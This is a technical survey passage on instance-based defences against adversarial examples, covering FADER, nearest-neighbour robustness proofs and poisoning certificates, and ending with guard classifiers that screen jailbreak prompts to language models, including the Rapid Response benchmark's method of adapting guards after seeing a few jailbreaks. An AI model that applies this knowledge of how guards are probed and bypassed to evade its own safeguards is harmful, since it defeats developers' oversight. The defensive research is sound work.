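Neural Rejection, which Melis and colleagues proposed in 2017, needs no adversarial examples for training. It replaces the network's output layer with a support vector machine that compares the last layer's features with training points. For each class, it computes

$$s(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\exp\left(-\gamma\lVert z-z_i\rVert_2^2\right)+b$$

where $z$ is the query's feature vector and the $z_i$ are feature vectors of training examples. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$. Examples with a weight of zero drop out, and those that remain are called support vectors. The system outputs the class with the highest score, or rejects the query if even that score is below a threshold.

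The farther a support vector is from the query, the less it contributes to the class score. With $\gamma=0.01$, one of the values used for MNIST, a support vector contributes 37 per cent of its weight at distance 10 and less than 2 per cent at distance 20. When a query is far from all the training data, every class score approaches its constant $b$ and the system rejects the query.

Deep Neural Rejection, the multi-layer form, trains one such classifier on each of three layers and feeds their scores into a fourth classifier. The system can then use earlier layers that an attack may have changed less, but those layers have longer feature vectors. On CIFAR-10, one of them has 4,096 features, compared with 512 for the last layer.

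Like most kernel classifiers, both versions are instance-based. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images used to train the detector, Neural Rejection kept 5,257, while the final classifier in the multi-layer version kept all of them.

### Prototypes that training can move

Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, replaced the support vector machines with small radial basis function networks. The new decision function looks almost the same:

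$$s(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n'}\beta_i\exp\left(-\gamma_i\lVert z-\mu_i\rVert_2^2\right)+b$$

In the original function, every prototype $z_i$ is the feature vector of a training example, and all prototypes share one width, set by $\gamma$. In FADER, the engineer chooses the number of prototypes, $n'$, before training. Gradient descent then adjusts each prototype's position $\mu_i$ and width parameter $\gamma_i$ together with the weights. A prototype can replace many support vectors by moving to the middle of a cluster and widening to cover it. In a two-dimensional illustration with three classes, the support vector machine kept 34 points, whereas FADER needed three.

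The result is a parametric model, because its prototypes are learned values, like a network's weights, and their number does not grow with the training set. FADER still compares each query with reference points, but these need not match any training example, so the operator can delete the training set. However, the operator can no longer update the detector by adding or removing an example, and has to retrain it instead.

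The journal version, by Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2022), added memory figures, running times and a third dataset, ImageNet10, which contains ten ImageNet classes. In the table below, each arrow points from the original detector to its FADER version.

| Dataset | Layers | Prototypes | Memory for prototypes | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One | 736 → 10 | 188 KB → 3 KB | 98.4% → 98.5% |
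| MNIST | Three | 14,567 → 560 | 43 MB → 4 MB | 96.1% → 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | One | 5,257 → 100 | 22 MB → 0.4 MB | 91.5% → 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three | 25,555 → 1,000 | 311 MB → 22 MB | 91.3% → 89.2% |
| ImageNet10 | One | 4,103 → 50 | 134 MB → 2 MB | 89.4% → 88.2% |
| ImageNet10 | Three | 18,957 → 550 | 571 MB → 16 MB | 89.4% → 87.4% |

Several of these totals differ from the published ones because the published totals do not equal the sum of their parts. For the original three-layer detectors, Crecchi and colleagues give 11,527 prototypes on MNIST and 14,854 on ImageNet10, totals that leave out some of the layers. The 2020 version gives 900 instead of 1,000 for FADER on CIFAR-10. With the corrected totals, the three-layer reductions are about 26-fold on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 34-fold on ImageNet10. The published reductions are 20-, 28- and 27-fold, respectively. The 16 MB for ImageNet10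 is also recalculated from the prototype counts; the published figure is 6 MB.

With one layer, accuracy hardly changed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the number of prototypes fell by a factor of more than 50, so most of the stored examples were unnecessary for classifying ordinary pictures. Accuracy fell slightly more on ImageNet10 and for the three-layer detector on CIFAR-10.

### How the detectors did under attack

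Crecchi and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack. It lowers the score of the true class and raises the highest score among the other classes, excluding the reject class, so that the system accepts the altered image but mislabels it. An attack that ignores the detector might stop in a region where the system rejects every input.

Far from the support vectors, the exponentials are almost flat, so gradient attacks such as PGD barely move. At every step, the adaptive attack therefore tries a range of step sizes, each twice the last, and uses the one that helps most. The 2020 version also computed gradients on a copy of the multi-layer detector with wider kernels, which are less flat.

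The next table gives the share of test inputs that each system handled correctly, with $\ell_2$ limits of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

| System | MNIST, ordinary PGD | MNIST, adaptive step size | CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD | CIFAR-10, adaptive step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 25% | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| Neural Rejection | 82% | 60% | 43% | 46% |
| FADER, one layer | 84% | 59% | 40% | 46% |
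| Deep Neural Rejection | 100% | 71% | 95% | 53% |
| FADER, three layers | 74% | 62% | 40% | 45% |

For the one-layer detectors, FADER lost almost no measured robustness, and the accuracy curves at other perturbation limits were also similar. The three-layer version lost more, with 45 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 53 per cent for Deep Neural Rejection. Some of that gap may come from gradient masking, since FADER's wider, smoother kernels may be easier to attack. Deep Neural Rejection kept 95 per cent accuracy under ordinary PGD and fell to 53 per cent when the attack used an adaptive step size, and a better attack might reduce it further.

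The scoring also favours all four detectors. Crecchi and colleagues set the threshold so that each system rejected 10 per cent of clean inputs. The clean accuracies in the earlier table cannot count these rejections as errors, because a system that rejects a tenth of all digits cannot label 98 per cent of them correctly. Under attack, a rejection counts as a success even if the system would also have rejected the unaltered input. Tramèr's definition would count such inputs as failures, which could lower each detector's score by up to ten points.

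That would be enough to eliminate the one-layer detectors' advantage on CIFAR-10, where ordinary PGD was the stronger attack and left them only two to five points ahead of the undefended network. The limit of 0.2 is also small compared with the average change of 1.24 that fooled Sitawarin and Wagner's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The networks and measures differ, but there is no evidence here that rejection was nearly as effective as adversarial training on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the detectors' lead of about 40 points is too large for the scoring to explain.

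Aldahdooh and colleagues tested Deep Neural Rejection with larger changes. Under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it rejected 11 per cent of adversarial examples and 10 per cent of clean images, so a rejection was almost no evidence that an input was adversarial. They used default settings for the support vector machines, whereas Crecchi and colleagues tuned theirs. One advantage over LID and kernel density was that the detector had not learned from any particular attack, so its average detection rate on CIFAR-10 was about the same for examples from the substitute network (29 per cent) as for those from the protected network (27 per cent).

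### How much time fewer prototypes save

The 2020 version of *FADER* counted prototypes but did not measure running time. A rough estimate from the layer sizes suggests that FADER could save little computation for the one-layer detector. The CIFAR-10 network performs about 170 million multiply-adds per picture. Comparing the query with 5,257 prototypes of 512 numbers each adds 2.7 million, or 1.6 per cent of a forward pass, and FADER reduces this to 0.03 per cent. For the three-layer detector, the estimated added computation falls from 23 to 1.6 per cent.

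The 2022 measurements show a larger effect. The undefended CIFAR-10 network took 1.21 seconds to classify 5,000 pictures. With Neural Rejection it took 2.58 seconds, and with the FADER version 1.26. If the network itself took the same time in each case, FADER cut the time spent on detection from about 1.4 seconds to 0.05.

The estimate and the measurements differ partly because Crecchi and colleagues ran the network on a graphics card and the detectors on an ordinary processor, which does arithmetic much more slowly. If both had run on the graphics card, Neural Rejection would probably have added little time, and FADER's main benefit would have been saving memory.

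The three-layer version's time fell from 16.93 to 4.89 seconds, which is still four times as long as the undefended network took. By the estimate above, it does no more arithmetic than the original one-layer detector, yet its share of the time was almost three times as large. Copying the outputs of earlier layers from the graphics card to the processor may explain part of the difference. On ImageNet10, the number of prototypes fell 34-fold, but the three-layer detector's total time fell only from 73 to 50 seconds.

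These timings conflict with the ratings of Aldahdooh and colleagues, who scored detectors' computational demands on a three-step scale. They judged that Deep Neural Rejection added no delay because it could run in parallel with the network. But running in parallel can't prevent a delay when the detector takes 13 times as long as the network. They did leave it out of their largest experiment because training it took so much computation.

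### Measured costs in 2026

Kaul and colleagues measured seven detectors on CIFAR-10. Their own detector compares a picture's neighbours in the network's feature space with its neighbours in a second space, which is made by scaling each pixel value up to a whole number and rounding it to a neighbouring prime. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether to round up or down. For example, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which rounds to 37 or 41.

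The detector finds a picture's eight nearest stored examples and three cluster centres in each of two spaces, one of features and one of rounded pixels. An attack moves the picture's features towards another class but affects the rounded pixels differently, so the two sets of neighbours no longer correspond in the usual way. The detector computes six measures of disagreement between them and passes these to a support vector machine. Because it searches stored examples, it is instance-based unless the operator fixes how many are stored.

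| Detector | What it compares | Seconds per picture | Main memory | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Outputs for the picture and simplified copies | 0.005 | 0.25 GB | 0.17 GB |
| MagNet | The picture and its reconstruction | 0.012 | 0.78 GB | 0.10 GB |
| MetaAdvDet | Nothing stored; a trained classifier decides | 0.105 | 3.30 GB | 0.00 GB |
| Multiple Perturbation Detector | Responses to several perturbations | 0.115 | 0.20 GB | 11.80 GB |
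| Kaul and colleagues | Neighbours in two spaces | 0.120 | 0.62 GB | 2.04 GB |
| Mahalanobis | Features and class averages | 0.141 | 0.68 GB | 0.10 GB |
| Be Your Own Neighborhood | The picture and altered copies of itself | 0.152 | 2.00 GB | 0.60 GB |

The Mahalanobis detector, which stores almost nothing, was slower than the one that searches for neighbours. With ten classes and 512 features, computing its distances takes under 3 million multiplications per layer, too few to account for 0.141 seconds. Most of the time probably goes on running the network and computing the gradients used to nudge the input. Its memory figures are also hundreds of times larger than its averages and covariance matrices, so they must consist mostly of the network and supporting software. The table therefore shows the total time and memory the available implementations use, but not how much of either is due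 to keeping a store.

The new detector was also the most accurate of the seven. Under PGD it classified 97.8 per cent of inputs correctly, compared with 74.4 per cent for feature squeezing, which was 24 times as fast. Kaul and colleagues then designed two adaptive attacks for an attacker who knows everything except the secret bits, and accuracy stayed between 84 and 90 per cent on three datasets. The bits are a reasonable secret because they are easy to replace, like the random rotation in Loh and Lee's index.

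However, both attacks penalise any movement of the picture's features away from the original's. This hinders the attacks, because the features have to move for the label to change. Neither attack directly tries to reduce the six measures of disagreement or to make the altered picture resemble a clean picture of the wrong class. An attack of that kind defeated the kernel density detector and could lower the 84 to 90 per cent considerably.

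## What can be proved about nearest-neighbour rules

Most of the robustness figures so far for instance-based defences were measured by attacking them, and a better attack could lower any of these figures. For a plain nearest-neighbour rule, the distances between the query and the stored points are enough to prove that no change to the query below a certain size can alter the label, whatever the attack. Other theorems describe what happens as the number of stored points grows, or when an attacker can add or change them.

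### The safe radius of one nearest neighbour

Suppose k = 1. Let $a$ be the stored point nearest to the query $x$, and let $b$ be the nearest stored point with a different label. If an attacker moves the query by $\delta$, its distance to $a$ grows by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert$. Its distance to $b$ shrinks by at most the same amount, and every other point with a different label started at least as far away as $b$. The label therefore cannot change while

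$$\lVert x-a\rVert+\lVert\delta\rVert<\lVert x-b\rVert-\lVert\delta\rVert,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert<\frac{\lVert x-b\rVert-\lVert x-a\rVert}{2}$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the query's safe radius. The argument works for any norm, as long as the search and the perturbation limit use the same one.

For example, put the query at (0, 0), $a$ at (1, 0) and $b$ at (0, 3). The distances are 1 and 3, so the safe radius is 1. The true boundary is the line of points equally far from $a$ and $b$, and its distance from the query is

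$$\frac{\lVert x-b\rVert^2-\lVert x-a\rVert^2}{2\lVert a-b\rVert}=\frac{9-1}{2\sqrt{10}}\approx 1.26$$

The safe radius is smaller because it allows for an attacker who moves directly away from $a$ and directly towards $b$ at once. Sitawarin and Wagner note that this is possible only when the query lies on the line between $a$ and $b$.

Adding a point at (−3.1, 0) with the same label as $b$ brings the boundary to 1.05 from the query. The new point is farther from the query than $b$ is, but the query lies directly between the new point and $a$. The safe radius of 1 still holds. An exact calculation may have to consider every stored point, whereas the safe radius needs only the two distances.

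### Why exact answers become intractable for larger k

An exact attack has to search every region of inputs that share the same k nearest neighbours. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* shows that the number of regions can grow as fast as $n^k$ for n stored examples. A store of 2,000 digits has 2,000 regions with k = 1, but can have up to 1.3 billion with k = 3. Heuristic attacks avoid this search, so they can find a successful change but cannot prove that no smaller one exists.

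Sitawarin and Wagner left larger k to future work, but the same argument gives an easily computed safe radius for any odd k. If k = 2m − 1, a majority is m votes. Let $a_m$ be the distance from the query to the m-th nearest stored point with the winning label, and $b_m$ the distance to the m-th nearest point with any other label. The winning label keeps its majority while $a_m<b_m$. Moving the query by $\delta$ changes each distance by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert$, so the safe radius is $(b_m-a_m)/2$.

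In the five-point store of cats and dogs, with k = 3 and the query at (2, 2), the second-nearest cat is 1.41 away and the second-nearest dog is 2.24 away. No change to the query smaller than 0.41 can change its classification from cat to dog, and the true distance to the boundary is 0.42.

### How many neighbours a robust vote needs

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) studies how the choice of k affects robustness as the number of stored examples grows without limit. It assumes two classes and straight-line distance. The first result is that, if k stays fixed, the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted class shrinks towards zero wherever the label is uncertain, meaning that near-identical inputs sometimes belong to different classes.

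Suppose that 90 per cent of the inputs near a query are cats and 10 per cent are dogs, with no way to tell them apart, and that k = 3. Any three neighbouring stored points are all dogs with probability 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the store contains 5,000 separate groups of three very close to the query, the probability that at least one group is all dogs is over 99 per cent. An attacker can then move the query into that group with a tiny change. Accuracy on unaltered inputs does not reveal this weakness, because even with k = 1 the rule would label 82 per cent of such inputs correctly.

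Increasing k solves the problem if k grows fast enough. Wang and colleagues prove that when k is of the order of $\sqrt{dn\log n}$, for $n$ stored points with $d$ coordinates, the vote becomes robust wherever the most accurate possible classifier is robust. With that many neighbours, each label's share of the vote is close to its true probability everywhere at once, so no group of unusual points can decide the result.

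This value of k is impractical for pictures. Ignoring constant factors, MNIST, with 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each, would need a k of about 23,000. CIFAR-10 would need a k of about 41,000 with only 50,000 training pictures, and a vote among that large a share of them would hardly depend on the query. Wang and colleagues leave open whether k has to grow this fast.

### Removing points that conflict

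Their alternative is to keep k = 1 and delete stored points that lie close to points of the other class. The engineer chooses a distance $r$ and proceeds as follows:

- For each stored point, take a vote among its nearest neighbours. If the majority is large enough, record the winning label as that point's confident label. In a test with 2,000 points, this meant that more than 95 per cent of about 157 neighbours had to agree.
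- Mark a point for keeping if its own label matches its confident label and every stored point within $r$ has the same confident label.
- Keep all the marked points and as many others as possible, so that no two points with different labels remain within $r$ of each other.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the resulting rule is robust in densely populated regions where one label is clearly more likely. In their experiments, it outperformed ordinary 1-nearest-neighbour classification on an artificial two-dimensional dataset and at predicting the age of shellfish from seven measurements. On MNIST 1s and 7s, it was slightly less accurate under small changes to the images and more accurate under large ones. They attribute the difference to density, since 2,000 digits are few for a 784-dimensional space. The experiments used heuristic attacks, so the theorem is better evidence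 of robustness than the scores.

Yang and colleagues proposed a simpler method, adversarial pruning, in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*. It keeps the largest possible set of stored points in which points with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. To find this set, it builds a graph linking every pair of points that have different labels and are too close, then deletes the fewest points needed to remove every link. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the best solution quickly. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case, but a simple greedy method fully separates the points while deleting at most twice as many as necessary.

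The table shows results for k = 1 and $r=0.3$. The mean changes come from the exact method because k = 1. They are measured in $\ell_\infty$ distance on features scaled from 0 to 1. The researchers first compressed each picture to 25 numbers.

| Task | Points stored | Accuracy | Mean smallest successful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 13,007 → 11,128 | 97.5% → 96.5% | 0.070 → 0.097 |
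| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or shirt | 12,000 → 7,348 | 80.0% → 76.5% | 0.029 → 0.075 |
| Forest cover type | 2,000 → 1,417 | 72.5% → 68.5% | 0.066 → 0.289 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 568 → 379 | 69.5% → 66.0% | 0.035 → 0.164 |
| Fourclass (artificial data) | 662 → 453 | 100% → 75.0% | 0.090 → 0.278 |

Pruning made the rule more robust on all nine datasets tested and reduced memory by 14 to 39 per cent on these five. That saving is modest compared with *FADER*, which cut the number of prototypes more than fiftyfold by moving them. The loss of accuracy was small on some tasks and severe on Fourclass. Too large an $r$ can also delete an entire class. With $r=0.5$, only 6,000 of the 12,000 clothing pictures remained, and accuracy fell to 49.5 per cent.

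Adding adversarial examples to the stored data, the nearest-neighbour equivalent of adversarial training, made 1-nearest-neighbour classification less robust on eight of the nine datasets. A likely reason is that each added example lies close to points of another class, whereas pruning eliminates such close pairs.

### Robust near stored points, but not always right

If the pruning, the search and the perturbation limit all use the same norm, every stored point has a safe radius of at least $r$, because the distance to $a$ is zero and the distance to $b$ is at least $2r$. The guarantee weakens with distance from the store. If a query is at distance $s$ from its nearest stored point, every point with a different label is at least $2r-s$ away, so the safe radius is at least

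$$\frac{(2r-s)-s}{2}=r-s$$

The guarantee does not cover queries farther than $r$ from every stored point. It also does not apply to the experiments in the table, because Yang and colleagues pruned by $\ell_\infty$ distance but searched for neighbours by Euclidean distance.

Pruning can reduce robustness at a particular query. In the five-point store, setting $r=1.15$ requires cats and dogs to be at least 2.3 apart. Cat B is too close to two dogs, so pruning deletes it. The nearest remaining cat and dog are 3.16 apart, which gives every stored point a safe radius of at least 1.58. But cat B was the nearest cat to the query at (2, 2), and with k = 1 the query's safe radius drops from 0.50 to 0.29.

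The guarantee also covers only whether the label changes, not whether it is correct. If a photograph of a new cat is closest to a stored photograph of a dog, the rule labels it "dog" and keeps that label under small changes. This can happen even when the stored classes are well separated, because the store may contain no cat of that kind.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, prove that both problems disappear as the store grows without limit, if the true classes (not just the stored examples) are more than $2r$ apart. Almost every new input then has a stored example of its own class very close to it, and robust accuracy at any radius below $r$ approaches 100 per cent, even with k = 1.

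Some local rules lack this property, including the histogram classifier, which divides the space into cells and takes a vote within each, with a default label for empty cells. However much data there is, a small change can push an input into an empty cell with the wrong default. In a simulation with two separated classes, robust accuracy approached 100 per cent for the nearest neighbour and 50 per cent for the histogram.

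If the classes overlap, no classifier can reach 100 per cent. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that, given enough examples, pruning followed by nearest-neighbour classification approaches the highest robust accuracy any classifier could achieve. The best robust classifier is not always the most accurate one. If every input is within $r$ of a point where the other label is likelier, the most accurate rule has a robust accuracy of zero, whereas giving every input the same label would score 50 per cent. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's theorem supports pruning, but it does not give the number of examples needed, which for photographs could be far larger than any real dataset.

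### Fewer examples than training on balls

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, compared the number of examples that nearest neighbours and adversarial training need. They assume that each class occupies a smooth surface of low dimension within the space of all inputs, and that the surfaces are at least $2\rho$ apart. A robust classifier must correctly label every point within $\varepsilon$ of a surface, where $\varepsilon<\rho$. Suppose that every point on a surface has a training example of its class within distance $t$:

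- An altered query is at most $\varepsilon+t$ from an example of its own class and at least $2\rho-\varepsilon$ from every other class. The nearest neighbour is therefore correct if $t<2(\rho-\varepsilon)$.
- They model adversarial training as a learner that is correct inside a ball of radius $\rho$ around each training example and may do anything elsewhere. The altered query has to fall inside one of these balls, which requires $t\le\rho-\varepsilon$.

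Nearest neighbours can therefore work with examples about twice as far apart. On a surface with $m$ dimensions, halving the spacing takes about $2^m$ times as many examples. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also worked out the exact requirements for two flat, parallel surfaces. The learner then needs at least $2^{m/2}$ times as many examples as the nearest neighbour, which is 32 times for ten dimensions and about 1,000 times for twenty. Sitawarin and Wagner estimated that MNIST digits have about 13 dimensions locally, which would give a factor of about 90 if the digits lay on flat surfaces.

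Nearest neighbours have this advantage because most directions in a high-dimensional space lead away from the surface. Moving the query in such a direction increases its distance to all nearby examples by similar amounts, so the nearest one usually stays the nearest. The balls cover very little of the space around the surface, and for a fixed number of examples, the share they cover approaches zero as the number of input coordinates grows.

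The comparison is weakest in its model of adversarial training, which lets the classifier behave arbitrarily outside the balls around the training examples. A real network can generalise from one training picture to another, and the best adversarially trained networks are robust on about three-quarters of new CIFAR-10 pictures. Nearest neighbours on raw pixels are far less accurate on that dataset, even without an attack. The theorem shows that guarantees around the training examples alone would be an inefficient way to make a classifier robust, but it doesn't show that real adversarial training needs more data than a neighbour search.

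Khoury and Hadfield-Menell later applied the same geometry to networks in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019). Their method replaces the ball around each training example with a Voronoi cell, the region closer to that example than to the others. The paper reports state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST for its time and competitive results on CIFAR-10. The trained network is still a parametric defence because it needs the neighbours only during training.

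### A certificate that passes through a network

Nearest-neighbour defences usually search a network's features, and a safe radius measured between feature vectors guarantees nothing about pixels unless the network limits how far a small change to the picture can move its features. In their 2019 paper on single-layer kNN, Sitawarin and Wagner used a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so two feature vectors are never farther apart than the pictures they came from. If the safe radius between feature vectors is 0.5, an attacker therefore has to change the picture by at least 0.5 too.

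They trained an autoencoder of this kind on MNIST, with an extra loss term that pushed classes apart, and classified each test digit by its single nearest neighbour. The last two columns below give the share of test digits that the rule labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under any smaller $\ell_2$ change.

| Features searched | Clean accuracy | Mean safe radius | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 |
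|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.8% | 0.96 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First layer | 97.0% | 0.86 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Third layer | 97.5% | 0.43 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Bottleneck layer | 97.5% | 0.39 | 26.7% | 0.0% |

The paper's main result uses the network's first layer, which certifies 80 per cent of digits at a distance of 0.5 and 36 per cent at 1. The network added only 0.2 points of clean accuracy, and it weakened the guarantee, since raw pixels did slightly better at both distances. Deeper layers did worse because the network can shrink distances, and it brought examples of different classes closer together. A network would be more useful on photographs, where pixel distances are a poor guide to class, but Sitawarin and Wagner did not report certificates for CIFAR-10. They concluded that scaling up would require networks that preserve distances better.

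The bound is also loose. A heuristic attack on the first-layer version needed a mean change of 1.82, about twice the mean safe radius, and the true average lies between the two. Lipschitz-margin training, an earlier parametric method that needs no store, had a slightly higher average guarantee, 1.02, and a clean accuracy of about 95 per cent. An $\ell_2$ guarantee also covers only very small $\ell_\infty$ changes. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.018 already gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5, whereas the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit on MNIST is 0.3.

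The certificate's main advantage is that it requires only one forward pass and the distances to two stored points, whereas randomised smoothing can require thousands of passes. The nearest-neighbour search has to be exact, however. If an approximate index misses the nearest point with a different label, the calculated radius may be too large.

### Attackers who write to the training data

A safe radius is guaranteed only if the stored training set is intact. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts, alters or deletes training examples instead of changing the query. With k = 1, a single mislabelled point placed next to the query can be enough to change the prediction.

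Larger votes are harder to overturn. Suppose that k = 50 and the neighbours vote 40 to 10 for "cat" over "dog". An inserted dog that lands near the query pushes out the farthest of the 50 neighbours. At worst that neighbour is a cat, and the vote becomes 39 to 11. After 14 insertions, the vote is at worst 26 to 24, and "cat" still wins. The fifteenth could produce a tie. Altering or deleting a stored example also replaces at most one neighbour, so the same limit applies to any mixture of 14 changes. In general, if the top label has $s_a$ votes and the runner-up has $s_b$, the number of changes that cannot alter the result is

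$$\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

or sometimes one more if ties go to the top label. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved this bound and used it to calculate certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the rule must still label correctly after a given number of changes. Even a unanimous vote of 50 tolerates only 24 changes, so they set k to 5,000. A larger k tolerates more poisoning but lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

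Jia and colleagues also tested a rule that takes a vote among all stored examples within a fixed distance of the query. This rule allows a stronger proof because the attacker has a limited number of changes for the whole test set. Each stored example has only one label, so deleting it cannot remove both a vote for 3 on one test digit and a vote for 8 on another. An attacker may be able to change either result but not both. By analysing such groups together, they raised certified accuracy on MNIST by 15.1 percentage points against an attacker who can poison 1,000 training examples.

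Jia and colleagues compared the fixed-distance rule with two methods that also take votes, but among trained classifiers. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) splits the training set into separate parts and trains one classifier on each, while bagging trains each classifier on a random sample of the set. Both are parametric defences when the number of networks is fixed. Jia and colleagues adjusted the methods to have similar accuracy without an attack. With 1,000 poisoned MNIST examples, the fixed-distance rule's certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than DPA's.

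The fixed-distance rule's lead over DPA depends on what the attacker may do. DPA used 2,500 classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the data, and altering an example can affect two of them, because the example may move from one part to another. Altering 1,000 examples could therefore corrupt 2,000 votes, and 1,250 are enough to tie even a unanimous vote. DPA's certified accuracy at that level must be zero, so the fixed-distance rule's was about 41 per cent and bagging's about 18. If the attacker could only insert 1,000 examples, each would enter just one part, and DPA could still certify digits on which more than 90 per cent of its classifiers agreed. About two-thirds of the fixed-distance rule's lead over bagging came from analysing test inputs in groups, and about eight points came from the rule itself.

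The neighbour vote is also simpler to run. It needs one search over 60,000 stored vectors, whereas DPA runs each query through 2,500 classifiers, each trained on about 24 digits.

The same bound covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker poisons the training data so that any query containing a chosen pattern gets the wrong label. Jia and colleagues used a small white square in the corner of the picture as the pattern. Certified accuracy was about the same as for other poisoning attacks, because adding the square to a query hardly affected its predicted label when the stored examples were clean.

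All these bounds assume that the attacker can change the stored examples but not how the system measures distance. Jia and colleagues therefore computed features with a fixed formula that records the directions of edges in a picture and needs no training data. When they switched to CLIP on CIFAR-10, kNN's certified accuracy with 500 poisoned examples rose by 43.0 points, but that guarantee holds only if nobody poisoned the 400 million captioned images used to train CLIP. If an attacker has poisoned the feature network, the features of every query and stored example may change, and all 50 votes in the example could change at once.

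Deep kNN and the single-layer design usually train the feature network on the same examples they store, so an attacker who can write to the store before training can also influence the features. The limit of 14 changes then no longer holds. DPA avoids this problem if each classifier learns its features only from its own part of the data, because a poisoned example then affects at most two votes. To keep the limit, an operator of a nearest-neighbour system would have to train the feature network on separate data that the attacker cannot reach, or give up learned features and much of the accuracy they provide.

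## Classifiers that guard language models

The proofs about nearest-neighbour rules assume that an attacker can alter an input only slightly, but someone who wants a language model's help with something harmful can reword the whole request. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold. Many developers therefore add a guard, a classifier that screens prompts, replies or both. A guard can miss an attack or refuse a harmless request. Wrongful refusals matter a great deal because almost all traffic is harmless.

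Like defences for image classifiers, guards can be parametric or instance-based.

### How each kind screens a prompt

The usual parametric guard is a language model that engineers have fine-tuned to output a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. A linear probe is much cheaper, because it reuses activations that the protected model computes anyway. At each token $t$ (a word or part of a word), it computes

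$$p_t=\sigma(w^{\top}h_t+b)$$

where $h_t$ lists the activations, training sets $w$ and $b$, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability of harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

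An instance-based guard converts the prompt into an embedding, which is a feature vector for text, and retrieves the most similar stored examples. It can then decide by a vote of their labels or give the examples to another language model that judges the prompt. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early system of the second type, Nvidia's NeMo toolkit, which uses kNN to find similar stored examples and passes them to a language model that decides what happens next.

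KNNGuard, which Abdelfattah and colleagues introduced, uses votes. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, describes how it works:

- Store 50 prompts that the guard should allow and 50 that it should reject. For each, keep the activations of a language model at the last token, from nine layers.
- For each query, find the 13 nearest stored prompts at each layer. Each votes with a weight of $1/d$, where $d$ is its distance from the query, and the layer's score is the share of the total weight that belongs to rejected prompts.
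- Average the nine scores, giving more weight to layers that separate the two groups well.
- Repeat the vote with embeddings from a small text encoder, and use whichever result is more decisive. If neither is clearly more decisive, blend the two.

Suppose a layer used three neighbours: a rejected prompt at distance 0.2 and allowed prompts at 0.4 and 0.5. Their weights would be 5, 2.5 and 2, and the score would be 5/9.5, or 0.53. The rejected prompt would outweigh the two allowed ones because it is much closer.

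This store is far smaller than those used in image defences. With 2,560 activations per layer, it holds about 2.3 million numbers, and comparing a query with all of them takes about 2.3 million multiplications. The 4-billion-parameter models that Ronchetti tested need over a thousand times as many multiplications for each token they process. Because the store is capped at 100 examples, KNNGuard is strictly speaking parametric, but an operator still updates it like an instance-based guard, by changing the examples.

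### Adapting to a new attack from a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on the same attacks. They doubted that any guard could stop every jailbreak in advance, so they measured how well a guard adapts after its operator has seen a few successful ones. Their benchmark contains six published attack strategies. The operator sees one or more examples of each, and the guard then faces new attacks that use either the same strategies (familiar attacks) or altered versions of them (unfamiliar attacks). The benchmark also measures how often the system refuses queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, filtered to remove inappropriate content.

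A few examples are not enough to train on, so a language model first writes up to 1,000 variants for each strategy. Five methods then use these variants in different ways.

| Method | What an update changes | What happens at query time |
|---|---|---|
| Guard Fine-tuning | The weights of Llama Guard 2 | The retrained guard gives a verdict |
| Embedding | The weights of a small classifier | The classifier scores the prompt's embedding |
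| Regex | A list of text patterns | The system blocks any prompt that matches a pattern |
| Guard Few-shot | A store of attacks | Llama Guard 2 sees the five most similar attacks, then gives a verdict |
| Defense Prompt | A store of attacks, each with a short reminder to the model | The system adds the reminder that belongs to a similar attack |

The first two methods retrain a parametric guard, and the last two use stored examples. Regex filtering falls in between because its list grows with the number of attacks but contains patterns rather than examples.

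With one example of each strategy, Guard Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6 per cent on familiar attacks and 93.6 per cent on unfamiliar ones, averaged over three protected models. Peng and colleagues present the first figure as a more than 240-fold reduction, but it depends on the very few attacks that still succeeded after the update. Each strategy had 100 test requests, so even if all 600 attacks on a model had succeeded before the update, only two or three would have succeeded afterwards.

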